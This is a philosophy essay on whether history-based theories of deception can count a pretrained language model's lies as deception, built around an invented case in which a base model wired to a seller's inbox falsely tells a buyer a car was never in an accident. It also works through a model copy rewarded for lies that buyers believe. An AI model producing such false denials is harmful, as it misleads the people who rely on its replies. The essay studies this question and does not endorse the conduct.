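# The Swampman objection and the lies of pretrained language models

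## Swampman, functions and the argument about language models

Swampman is an imaginary physical duplicate of a living person, created by pure chance. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, but nobody who met him could tell him from the original. Philosophers use him to test theories in which a thing's history determines its function or meaning. Several of these theories imply that Swampman's heart has no function and that he has no thoughts. Many philosophers find this unbelievable and count it against the theories.

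The same kind of objection arises for theories of deception. On a history-based account, something deceives only if it has the function of misleading, and it gets that function from a past in which misleading was beneficial. A harmless hoverfly's stripes meet this condition, because birds took the fly's striped ancestors for wasps and left them alone, which is why the stripes are still there. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't seem to meet it. Such a model can write a convincing lie, but on the face of it nothing in its training rewarded it for misleading anyone. If the lie still deceives, then something can deceive without the required history, and the account is false.

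### What a thing does and what it is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes William Harvey, who wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump the blood through the arteries. The noise can help a doctor detect a faulty valve, but nobody thinks that hearts thump for that purpose. So usefulness alone doesn't make an effect a function.

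Etiological theories explain a trait's function by its causal history, or etiology. *Function and Teleology* compares the heart with a windscreen wiper. Manufacturers put wipers on cars because wipers clear water. Similarly, there are creatures with hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. The noise hearts make doesn't explain why they exist, because natural selection never favoured a heart for its sound.

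Explaining a thing by its own effect is odd, since effects come after their causes. The philosopher Justin Garson raises the puzzle with zebras, whose stripes seem to keep biting flies from landing on them. This effect can still explain why today's zebras have stripes, because it occurred in earlier generations. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, those zebras did better than their plainer rivals, and today's zebras inherited the pattern.

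Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of an etiological theory in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

The formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip conducts the current, and he is still gripping because it does, so by the formula the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. The formula also fails for broken things. Pumping is still the function of a heart that cannot pump, but it is not one of that heart's consequences. Later authors therefore dropped the requirement that the item itself produce the effect, and required instead that past selection for the effect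 explain why the item is there. For Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. More generally, the *etiological function* of a trait or behaviour is the effect that explains, through past selection, why it exists or persists. Some authors also hold that a maker's or speaker's intention can confer such a function, as with the wipers.

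Ruth Millikan's version extends well beyond biology. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) applies one definition to body organs, learned behaviour, customs, words and tools. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and if it exists because they performed it. An item can also have what Millikan calls a derived function, which comes from its producer when the producer's own function is to bring something about by making items of that sort. The selection does not have to be Darwinian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists authors who accept learning, conditioning or the spread of cultural items as forms of selection, and Garson would even count a process in which some items outlast others without leaving copies. So the general idea does not rule out etiological functions for what a trained machine produces.

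Defining functions by history makes sense of failure. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener too badly made to open a can still has the function of opening cans. Such cases are harder to explain for accounts based only on present capacities. Robert Cummins, for instance, identifies an item's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan grants that clouds function *as* rain-makers there, just as a rock may function as a paperweight. But clouds have no purpose, so in her sense they have no function. The distinction between functioning as something and having the function of doing it will matter for the language model.

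A trait can also lose its function. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some authors therefore count only fairly recent selection when assigning functions.

### Davidson's story

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, told the Swampman story in a 1987 paper about self-knowledge. In the story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him made of different molecules. No one can tell the replica from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, appears to return his friends' greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles there.

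Davidson nevertheless insisted that the replica differs from him. It cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them. It cannot mean what he means by the word "house", because it never learned that sound in a setting that could give it meaning. He went further and wrote that he could not see how the replica could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

Davidson himself held a theory that appeals to history, so he did not offer Swampman as an objection to such theories. He was concerned with a puzzle about how people know their own minds. Hilary Putnam had argued that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on their surroundings. Someone who learned the word "water" among lakes of a different but similar-looking liquid would mean that liquid by it, even if she were physically just like a speaker on Earth. Davidson agreed. This view raised the worry that if outside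 facts help to fix what I think, and I may be ignorant of those facts, then I may not know what I think. Davidson wanted to keep the dependence on outside facts and get rid of the worry. He used Swampman to make the dependence vivid, since he and Swampman are alike in every relevant physical respect but only Davidson has thoughts.

His comparison with sunburn is more helpful than the swamp, I think most readers would find, because it involves no miracle.

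Two people's skin can be in exactly the same condition, yet only one of them is sunburned if the sun caused only one of the burns. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, but the word "sunburn" also implies how the skin got that way. Davidson thought that words for thoughts and meanings likewise imply something about causal history.

Davidson also allowed that a thing of accidental or artificial origin might think. Swampman only needs time to acquire the sort of causal history that would make it sensible to describe him as remembering things or speaking about them.

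### How the story became an objection

Millikan had published a similar story in 1984, in which a cosmic accident brings randomly moving molecules together into the reader's exact double. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) compares the two passages and notes that Davidson was troubled by his replica never having learned anything, while she was troubled by her double's lack of evolutionary history. Without that history, nothing in the double's body was there for a purpose. Its organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to some observer's interests. She writes that if its brain would make good soup for cannibals, then that is as much the brain's function as thinking.

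The step from missing functions to missing thoughts comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that try to explain, in terms acceptable to natural science, how a brain state can be about something. Any such explanation must allow for error. Someone who glimpses a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street may see it as a cat, and a good theory must count this as misrepresenting the paper, not as correctly representing a wider class of cats and cat-like litter. Functions look promising here because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Teleosemantic theorists therefore derive the standard by which a thought is correct or mistaken from the standard by which an organ works or malfunctions. The drawback is that a being without the right history has no functions, so it has no standards of either kind and therefore no thoughts.

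Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates how strange it would be for these standards to be missing. Suppose a clot blocks one of Lalor's coronary arteries and a duplicate of him materialises at that moment, clot included, clutching its chest in the same way. Something is wrong with Lalor, but on an etiological theory nothing is wrong with the duplicate, because its heart is not supposed to do anything.

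Philosophers who reject such results have turned Davidson's story against theories like Millikan's. Lalor calls them Swampman intuitionists. Contrary to Davidson, they hold that the duplicate's states have content and that any theory implying otherwise is mistaken. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, gives a clear version of their case. Swampman would wonder how he got into a swamp when a moment ago he was apparently sitting in a seminar room. Asked whether he would like a career in philosophy, he would consider the job market and give a thoughtful answer. He therefore seems to have representations without a selection history, and if he does, representation does not require one. Richmond finds an early form of the story in a 1976 paper by Christopher Boorse.

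The objection has been influential. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, in which Swampman was the most important factor keeping them from adopting teleosemantics. The survey covered one philosopher's circle of colleagues, so the sample was hardly representative. Defenders of the historical theories have answers to the objection, and Richmond accepts that these answers defeat Swampman as a straightforward counterexample.

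### The car-sale example

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of existing writing, a stage called pretraining. A *base model* has had only this training, and it simply continues documents. Given the first half of a recipe, it will usually produce more of the recipe, and given a letter, it may well produce a reply. The chat assistants most people know have also gone through post-training on demonstrations, human ratings or task rewards.

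Suppose someone selling a used car online has connected their inbox to a base model. For each message, a script assembles a document from the car's file and the correspondence so far, ending where the seller's answer would begin. The file includes a workshop's record of repairs after a collision. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident, and the model continues the document with "No, never." The script sends this reply without anyone reviewing it, and the buyer believes it.

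Suppose too that no person intends to mislead the buyer. The seller put the repair record in the file so that the answers would be accurate, and has not looked at the inbox since. Whoever wrote the script expected true replies, and the model's developers weren't thinking of car buyers. This matters because, on some accounts, intentions can confer functions. If the seller had set up the system hoping it would send false denials, the reply would be the seller's tool, and the case would be an ordinary human fraud.

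The repair record matters for a different reason. It put the correct answer in the text the model was continuing, and the reply still contradicted it. Without the record, the reply would look like a wrong guess. The record does not settle whether the reply is a lie or a blunder, but it makes the comparison with a dishonest seller natural. The example is invented, and experiments are needed to establish what base models have actually done.

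### Three claims that cannot all be true

The argument about language models comes from putting the car sale together with a history-based account of deception. Consider three claims:

1. Something deceives only if it has the etiological function of misleading.
2. The model's reply has no etiological function of misleading.
3. The model's reply deceives the buyer.

D stands for "the reply deceives" and F for "the reply has the function of misleading". Applied to the reply, the claims are D → F, not-F, and D. D → F and D together imply F, which contradicts not-F. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction, and logic does not determine which one to give up.

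Someone who raises the objection accepts claims (2) and (3) and rejects claim (1), the history-based account. One case is enough to refute the account if it is meant to cover everything that deceives. But if a biologist offers the account only as a definition of deceptive animal signals, a car advertisement is not a counterexample.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that the reply misled the buyer. In Millikan's terms, it functioned as a lie in this sale, in the way that a rock functions as a paperweight. But the buyer's false belief isn't enough to establish claim (1), which requires that misleading be what the reply is for. On that view, deceiving is like being sunburned, which depends on what caused the redness, and two replies that match word for word can differ in whether they deceive because of where they came from. For the objector, deceiving is more like having red skin, which one can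 see without knowing the cause.

The argument about language models has the same structure as the Swampman argument, with deception in place of thought. But Swampman lacks a history only because the thought experiment stipulates it, while claim (2), that the reply has no function of misleading, is about a real kind of machine that has a history. Pretraining repeatedly changes a network according to how well it predicts, which at least resembles selection, so the objector has to show that nothing in the process selected for misleading. The training text raises a further difficulty, because it includes false denials that people wrote to mislead their readers. If copies can take over the functions of their originals, as a new heart takes over the function of earlier hearts, the reply may have the function of misleading.

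Millikan grants that many people would ascribe functions to an accidental double such as Swampman. Part of her answer is that nothing in the actual world has ever been so neatly organised without also having the right history, though she does not rest her whole case on this. Base models, unlike Swampman, exist, so if they produce deception without the right history, that part of her answer fails for deception.

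A defender of the history-based account can also give up claim (3), that the reply deceives, and say that the buyer drew a false conclusion from a machine's error. The defender must then explain why the case looks so much like deceit. Perhaps people respond to the harm, or to the wording, which is what a dishonest seller would have written, or perhaps they tacitly imagine someone behind the message. Claim (1) can also be challenged separately, because some definitions of deception do not mention past selection. These definitions may disagree about whether the reply is deceptive, but if one of them is better on other grounds, claim (1) could be false regardless of how we judge the car case.

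## How history-based definitions separate deception from error

Definitions of deception between people usually require intention. Under such a definition, a seller who denies an accident deceives the buyer only if the seller intends the buyer to believe something false. This distinguishes a dishonest seller from an honest one who never heard about the accident, but it doesn't cover deception by insects.

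A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes his species' signal as he flies, and if a female answers with the right flashes, he flies down to mate with her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate those answers and eat the males that land. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses this behaviour, which James Lloyd had investigated, as a case study in deception. Biologists generally treat it as a core example, although a firefly surely doesn't intend to give anyone a false belief.

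Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, prefer a single account of deception to separate ones for people and the rest of nature. They point out that biologists already rely on intuitions about human liars when deciding which animals deceive, and that it may be hard to tell whether a monkey has any intention at all. Evolved traits also seem to have a purpose, as intentional acts do.

Without intention, though, it is harder to distinguish deceiving someone from misleading them by mistake. Subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the callers. If another capuchin gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator, the listeners may react in the same way, but that monkey has only made a mistake. Artiga and Paternotte require a definition of deception to distinguish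 such cases, and they call this requirement the *Error Condition*. Many biologists meet it by requiring that the sender benefit from the false signal, and often that the receiver be harmed, while Artiga and Paternotte use functions instead.

### A definition built on function

On their definition, a state M is deceptive if and only if:

1. M has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information, and
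2. M does lead to a misinformative state.

The word "state" is deliberately broad. It covers flashes and sentences, but also the egg-like structures on passion flowers that keep egg-laying butterflies away, which Artiga and Paternotte don't regard as signals. Condition (2) is needed because "deceive", like "convince", implies success. If the buyer had laughed at the denial, it would have been at most an attempt to deceive.

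Condition (1) excludes error. Capuchins have alarm calls because earlier calls, often enough, carried information about predators. The calls' function is not to misinform listeners, so a monkey that gives one by mistake doesn't deceive. The imitated flash of *Photuris* does have that function, because it exists today thanks to the males that mistook it for a mate's flash. A misleading trait that has only just arisen by mutation has no such history, and Artiga and Paternotte accept that it does not yet deceive.

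Artiga and Paternotte hold that intentions, as well as selection, can give things functions. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his sentence had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to, whether or not earlier copies of the sentence had succeeded. Some theorists of function would object, since they allow functions only to reproductions of earlier items. But Artiga and Paternotte understand a function as a reason for a thing's existence, and an intention can be such a reason just as past selection can.

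The car-sale example assumes that this second source is absent, so if the model's reply has the function of misleading, that function has to come from selection somewhere in the reply's history.

### Lies that help their victims

Artiga and Paternotte reject any requirement that deception benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived. Human lies come in every combination of benefit and harm. A white lie can help both parties, or help the listener but hurt the liar, and a person may risk their own reputation to spread a damaging false rumour. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a male named Nikkie and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie hold back, it deceived him, and we can tell this without knowing whether holding back harmed him.

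The argument is weaker for animals. Artiga and Paternotte found no case in nature where deception helps its target or hurts the deceiver, so they invent some, including an alarm call that names the wrong predator but still saves lives. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, describes a possible case from nature. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and their young learn to come for it. After an alarm, the adults make the same call without food, which draws the fledglings away from the predator and clearly benefits them. It is unknown whether this harms the caller, so Birch claims only that the deception is cooperative and possibly altruistic.

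In this account, gains and losses still help explain why deception usually looks the way it does. False impressions tend to lead to bad choices, and traits tend to acquire functions by helping their bearers. If both generalisations hold, deceivers will mostly gain and their victims will mostly lose. It is hard to say what a language model could gain from selling a car, but on this definition it can deceive the buyer without gaining anything.

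### How far the reply misled the buyer

The definition still needs an account of misinformative states. In 2017 Artiga and Paternotte left the choice open, and one of the candidates they mentioned comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures how much a message changes the probability of a state of the world. As Artiga and Paternotte report it, the information that a message m carries about a state q is

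I(m,q) = log₂(P(q|m)/P(q)),

where P(q) is the probability of q before the message and P(q|m) is its probability given the message. If the message makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the information is 0. A message that raises the probability of q has a positive value, and one that lowers it has a negative value. For Skyrms, a message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that actually obtains or raises the probability of one that does not.

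Suppose that the buyer starts out 40 per cent confident that the car has been in an accident. After reading "No, never", the buyer's confidence falls to 10 per cent. The accident did happen, so the reply's information about the true state is log₂(0.1/0.4) = log₂(0.25) = −2 bits. The probability of the false state, that there was no accident, rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which gives log₂(1.5), or about +0.58 bits. Both changes go in the wrong direction. (Skyrms himself uses objective probabilities, since a firefly may have no degrees of belief. With a human buyer, it seems natural to use the buyer's own confidence.)

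A crook who remembers the crash types "No, never" to the buyer. An honest seller who bought the car after the repair and doesn't know about the crash types the same thing. If the buyer trusts them equally, the calculation gives −2 bits in both cases, because the formula contains only the buyer's probabilities before and after the message.

The measure shows that the reply misled the buyer, and by how much, but not whether misleading was the reply's function. Misleading was its function only if such shifts in belief help explain why the reply is there. They do in the crook's case, because he wrote his reply to produce the shift, but not in the honest seller's. The measure can't show which of these cases the model's reply resembles, and a larger shift wouldn't settle it, since an innocent mistake can be extremely convincing.

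### From misinformation to false representation

Birch showed that Skyrms's notion also creates a problem for Artiga and Paternotte. Some messages are ambiguous only because the sender has no better message available.

A car website might have a single box for "previous damage", which owners must tick for anything from a scratched door to a serious crash. Before seeing whether the box is ticked, a buyer assigns a probability of 0.6 to no damage, 0.3 to scratches and 0.1 to a crash. A ticked box rules out no damage, so the probability of scratches rises to 0.75 and that of a crash to 0.25. If the car only has scratches, the owner has told the truth as well as the form permits, and the buyer is better informed than before. But the probability of a crash that never happened has risen, which is enough for misinformation by Skyrms's criterion. Because the box is there to put buyers in this state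 of mind, it would be deceptive under the 2017 definition. Skyrms avoids such results by adding conditions about benefit and harm, which Artiga and Paternotte have given up.

Artiga and Paternotte concede the point in a later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (2023). They now take a misinformative state to be a representational state with false content, and reject the probabilistic reading. On the revised definition, something is deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing a false representational state in the receiver by being a partial copy of a model. The model is whatever the deceiver imitates, such as the branch that a stick insect resembles. The ticked box no longer counts as deceptive, because it leaves the buyer with the true belief that the car has some damage.

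Artiga and Paternotte interpret the copying requirement broadly. They count a lie as a partial copy of what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence before. They compare such lies to a caterpillar that looks like a snake without resembling any particular species of snake.

Hiding the truth is no longer enough for deception either. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that sees one may be unable to tell which it is. The resemblance keeps the bird from learning something, but it doesn't make the bird represent anything falsely. In the car sale, a reply that ignored the buyer's question and praised the tyres would be evasive without being deceptive, unless it kept some false belief alive. (The revised wording also omits the requirement of success, which makes no difference here because the buyer believed the denial.)

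The actual reply, "No, never", easily meets the new requirements. It caused a false belief, and an honest seller of an undamaged car might write the same thing. A base model is best at imitating such sentences. Only the function is still in dispute, so the revision improves the definition but doesn't settle the case.

A drawback of this definition is that it needs a theory of what gives a receiver's states their content. Artiga and Paternotte say that several would work, including Millikan's. But if the theory derives content from history, nobody could deceive Swampman about a car, because he would have no representations that could be false.

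### Misleading people without knowing it

The capuchin case showed that an animal can mislead by mistake. Vladimir Krstić, a philosopher who adopts the functional approach, argues that people can also do the opposite and deceive without any intention to mislead. His model is an animal. When a western hognose snake fails to scare off a predator, it convulses, turns onto its back and lies there with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, gives four conditions under which an organism deceives by a behaviour M in a context C:

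1. M has a certain result, F, in C. (Playing dead deters predators.)
2. M brings about F by misleading.
3. The function of M in C is to mislead.
4. Because M has this function, it contributes to misleading someone.

The behaviour counts as deception because of conditions (3) and (4). The result in (1) and (2) explains how the behaviour came to have its function, but a particular act can deceive without achieving that result. If a snake fools a passing animal that had no interest in eating it, the snake has still deceived that animal. Conversely, a buyer may see through a seller's false denial but buy the car anyway, out of pity, in which case the seller gets the money without deceiving anyone.

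Krstić distinguishes a thing's function from its results by taking the function to be its most immediate selected effect. By this rule, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a result. Likewise, the function of playing dead is to mislead, and the predator's departure is a result. Artiga is among the critics of this rule.

Krstić's human example comes from Renaissance Venice, where some women dilated their pupils with an extract of the belladonna plant because people thought large pupils beautiful. According to research he cites, pupils widen most when someone looks at a person they find sexually stimulating, so dilated pupils may attract people by giving a false impression of arousal. If so, the drops worked by misleading people, though nobody at the time could have known it. Krstić concludes that the women were deceptive, because misleading was the function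 of what they did, but not deceitful, because they did not intend to mislead. The example depends on this conjecture about attraction, and readers who think large pupils are simply pretty will see no deception in it.

The distinction still helps with the car sale. It involves no deceit, because no person in the example intended a false denial. The behaviour could still be deceptive, because a behaviour can have the function of misleading even if nobody involved is aware of it.

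Krstić also borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents. In Austin's example, your donkey and mine graze in the same field. If I shoot yours because I think it is mine, I have made a mistake. If I aim at mine but it moves as I fire and I hit yours, that is an accident. Causing a false belief in either of these ways does not count as deception.

A base model could produce the false denial by accident, if it gives most of the probability to a truthful answer but the program draws an unlikely "No". But if the model gives "No" a high probability even with the repair record in its context, chance doesn't explain the denial. Then the denial is either something like a mistake or, if the model acquired this tendency because such denials mislead, deception.

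Functions can vary with the context, so Krstić's analysis needs care in specifying the context. A low-ranking vervet monkey named Kitui used to give leopard alarms whenever a strange male tried to join his group. The others fled into the trees, and the stranger stayed out. Krstić describes the context as one in which no leopard is present, but that also covers a call Kitui makes when he mistakes a bush for a leopard, which Krstić agrees would not be deception. To separate the two calls, the description has to include what triggered them, the stranger in one case and the bush in the other. The same applies to the model. A tendency to produce the words "No, never" in certain circumstances, such as when a seller has damage to hide, might have the function of misleading, even though the words don't have that function wherever they occur.

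### What can give a behaviour its function

Krstić relies on the theory of function in Garson's *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016), which allows a trait to acquire a function in two ways. The first is differential reproduction, where an activity helped its bearers leave more offspring or copies than others in a population did. The second is differential retention, where an activity helped the item last longer than others. Brain cells, for instance, don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do.

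Learning can create functions within a single lifetime through retention. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry gets its father's attention better than a milder one. The infant keeps using the piercing cry because it works, so attracting the father becomes that cry's function. A slightly older child might find that pretending to be hurt also works, and keep doing it because it does. Under Garson's theory, the pretence would then have the function of misleading, even though evolution did not select it and the child may never have planned it.

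The restriction to a population keeps the theory from assigning functions too freely. Waves wear down soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting the waves, or that an eroded rock has malfunctioned. Garson answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks do not. Critics replied that rocks do affect one another in this way when they smash together rolling down a mountain or turning in a tumbler. Garson grants that his earlier conditions fail to exclude these cases and that his notion of a population needs revising. The theory can assign functions to what pretraining produces only if the revised notion applies to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network during pretraining.

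### Birch's version without the word "function"

Because theories of function are so contested, Birch states his definition without the term. He counts a signal S as biologically deceptive in a state of the world X if and only if:

- (a) sending S in X makes the receiver behave in a certain way, B;
- (b) the receiver responds in this way not because B pays in X, but because B pays in some other state, X′, and S raises the probability of X′;
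- (c) the sender sends S in X as part of a strategy;
- (d) selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers doing B in X.

A male *Photinus* flies down (B) because doing so benefits him when a female of his own kind is waiting (X′), and the flash makes that more probable. In fact a predator is waiting (X), and the predator's strategy persists because males come down to it. By contrast, the ticked box on the car website counts as honest. Buyers respond to it with caution, which makes sense for scratched cars as well as crashed ones, so no other state explains their response.

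Birch's definition requires a history for the receiver, to explain why the deception works, and one for the sender, to explain why the sender attempts it. Suppose that the buyer in the car sale pays because of the denial. People act on such denials because doing so has usually turned out well when the car was sound, so conditions (a) and (b) hold. Condition (c) is arguable. Birch counts any pattern of the form "in this context, do that" as a strategy if it can be inherited across generations, and one might say that every copy of a model inherits its habits. Condition (d) is the obstacle. It requires a past in which buyers acted on false denials and the consequences helped to sustain the denials, but the inbox story includes no such past.

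If the reply is deceptive even though the definitions exclude it, that is a bigger problem for some of them than for others. Birch is defining a technical term for the study of animal behaviour and gives ordinary intuitions about deception little weight, so a strong feeling that the reply deceives does little to threaten his definition. Krstić wants one analysis for fireflies and human beings. He has also argued that the functional analysis is the best theory of deception now available, because it covers deceivers that send no signal and does not need a definition of manipulation, which nobody has yet given satisfactorily. Artiga and Paternotte are closer to the objector, because they think a good definition should count as deception what science and common sense do. But they treat this as a virtue and not a strict requirement, and could give up an agreed example if the theory gained enough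 elsewhere. The objector therefore needs to show both that the reply seems deceptive and that the loss from excluding it outweighs the benefits of the unified account.

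## What pretraining selects for

Claim (2) was that the model's reply has no etiological function of misleading. Whether this is true depends on how developers make base models. They repeat a small operation an enormous number of times, and the operation is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### One step of training

Suppose that the corpus, the collection of text on which the developers train the network, contains an old exchange about a used car. A buyer asked about accidents and the seller wrote "No, never." The training program gives the network the text up to the seller's answer, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then looks up the token that does come next, which is "No", and calculates a number called the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction this is

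loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If the network gave "No" a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The program finishes the step by using gradient descent to adjust the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. For each weight, the program works out how the loss would change if that weight were slightly higher or lower, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this makes the correct token more probable in that context and the other tokens less probable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* After a step on the words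 "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the network gives a higher probability to "way".

In pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the program compares them with the text. At the next position, the network again receives the real text as its context, even if it gave a different word a much higher probability. Its predictions never become part of a document, so the network writes nothing that anyone could read, believe or doubt.

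The text is the only thing the loss takes from outside the network. The formula doesn't include the buyer's beliefs or the car's condition. If the seller had been telling the truth, the same words would have produced the same loss and the same update. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly note that training directly pressures a model only to find plausible continuations, not to represent the truth.

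The buyer's reaction may well be in the corpus, though. If the next message is "Great, I'll come on Saturday", the program trains the network to predict that too. Pretraining can therefore produce a network that has a lot of information about which denials people believe. That information helps the network predict text, but the network had no part in causing those beliefs.

### Two histories, one set of weights

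A constructed example shows how little the arithmetic of prediction may differ from that of rewarding a lie. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "No" and "Yes". The network gives each a score, and a standard formula turns the scores a and b into probabilities:

p(No) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

At the moment the network gives "No" 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. The corpus has "No", so the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The derivative of the loss is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for the "No" score and +0.3 for the "Yes" score. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the "No" score up by 0.3 times the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each step, and pushes the "Yes" score down by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use, the probability of "No" would rise to about 0.81. (In a real network the program can't move the scores directly. It passes these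 pushes back to the weights that produced the scores.)

A second copy of the same network has the same weights and the same opening text but no corpus to supply the answer. This copy draws a token at random according to its probabilities. It draws "No", and the program sends the denial to a real buyer whose car has in fact been in a crash. The copy receives a reward of 1 if the buyer believes the denial and 0 otherwise. The simplest policy-gradient rule, a basic method for training on rewards, multiplies the learning rate by the reward and by the derivative of ln p for the token drawn. For "No", that derivative is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 with respect to the "No" score and −0.3 with respect to the "Yes" score. The buyer believes the denial, so the reward is 1, and the two copies receive the same update and finish the step with identical weights.

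Only the second copy has a history of being selected for misleading. Its weights changed because a buyer believed its false denial, and they would not have changed if she had disbelieved it. The first copy had no readers, so no reader's reaction could have affected its weights.

A single update is little basis for a function, but training can continue. The second copy will need more attempts, because it learns nothing when it draws "Yes" or when a buyer disbelieves its denial. Even if buyers believed every denial, its average push at the start would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.3 for the first copy. But if the opening text is the same each time, its weights after a hundred successful lies will match the first copy's weights after a hundred updates on the passage.

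Suppose training now stops and somebody connects both copies to inboxes. They will give the same probabilities to the same replies for as long as they run. On a history-based account, only the second copy's false denials deceive. This is close to a Swampman case, except that an engineer could build it. The objector will find the verdict absurd, since no examination of the finished networks could reveal which is which. The defender can answer that two patches of red skin may be just as hard to tell apart when only one is sunburned.

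The histories matter in practice during training. If buyers became suspicious, the second copy would stop moving towards "No" and the first would carry on. Once the weights are fixed, the difference explains how each copy got its habits but doesn't help predict what it will write. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract about what the internal states of AI systems represent, makes a related criticism. Researchers who study networks' internals usually want to explain how the parts contribute to what people now use the system for, but training may have stabilised those parts in some other role. A car buyer similarly wants to know whether she can rely on the inbox, and a theory of deception that can't help her with that needs some other use.

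### Whether gradient descent is selection

So far the example has assumed that gradient descent can select a habit in the way that gives it a function. If it can't, claim (2) follows immediately, because pretraining confers no functions. But this would create a problem for defenders of the history-based account, because gradient descent also made the changes in the copy that learned from fooling buyers. Even a network rewarded ten thousand times for successful lies would have no function of misleading, unless its developers' intentions supplied one, and the account would exclude a very clear case of machine deception. Its defenders therefore have good reason to want gradient descent to count as selection.

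Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives configurations of weights functions. They describe it as a form of artificial selection, in which configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, much as traits that increase fitness are more likely to persist. A configuration's function is then its role in minimising the loss. They see a crucial difference in that mutations are random, while the training program adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this doesn't affect their argument, because both processes optimise something and so give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

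That reply isn't enough, because an etiological function depends on past effects and not just on a goal. The striped zebras had real rivals, but in pretraining there is usually just one network. The program never runs a set of slightly different networks to see which predicts best. It calculates what a small change would do and then makes the change. This looks less like natural selection than like an engineer choosing a thicker beam because calculations show that it will hold.

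A better defence is based on what happens after the weights change. Similar passages recur in the corpus. The program barely changes weights that predict them well, because the errors are small, but alters weights that predict them badly. So a finished network has its weights partly because of what those weights did at earlier steps. This resembles what Garson calls differential retention.

It is easier to argue that the copy that learned from buyers has functions, because it tried out replies and the ones that worked became more frequent. Garson's infant learns the piercing cry in the same way. Pretraining is more like tracing letters in a copybook, where the right answer is already on the page. The two histories can change a model in the same way and still differ in how closely they resemble trial and error, so someone could consistently hold that rewards confer functions and pretraining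 does not.

Garson's requirement of a population is harder for both to meet. In his revised definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing by using common resources in a way that affects the others' ability to use them. Two mice running for one food pellet meet this condition. Rocks in a tumbler wear each other down, but they don't use up a common resource, so they don't form a population and their hardness has no function.

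The population inside a network can't consist of whole networks if there is only one. The weights are all of one type, but a weight only changes its value and never disappears, so it's unclear what it would mean for one weight to outlast another. Dispositions are more promising, since Garson already counts the infant's. The tendencies to continue a given text with "No" and with "Yes" share a limited supply of probability, because the probabilities of all the tokens must add up to 1. They arguably share the error as well. When the probability of "No" rises from 0.7 to 0.81, the push on its score drops from 0.3 to 0.19, and any other part of the network that was also starting to favour "No" gets less reinforcement than it otherwise would.

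It is debatable whether a disposition "uses" probability the way a mouse uses food. Garson illustrates shared resources with pellets and pools of water. But an infant's cries don't consume food or water either, so a reading strict enough to exclude the network might also exclude the infant.

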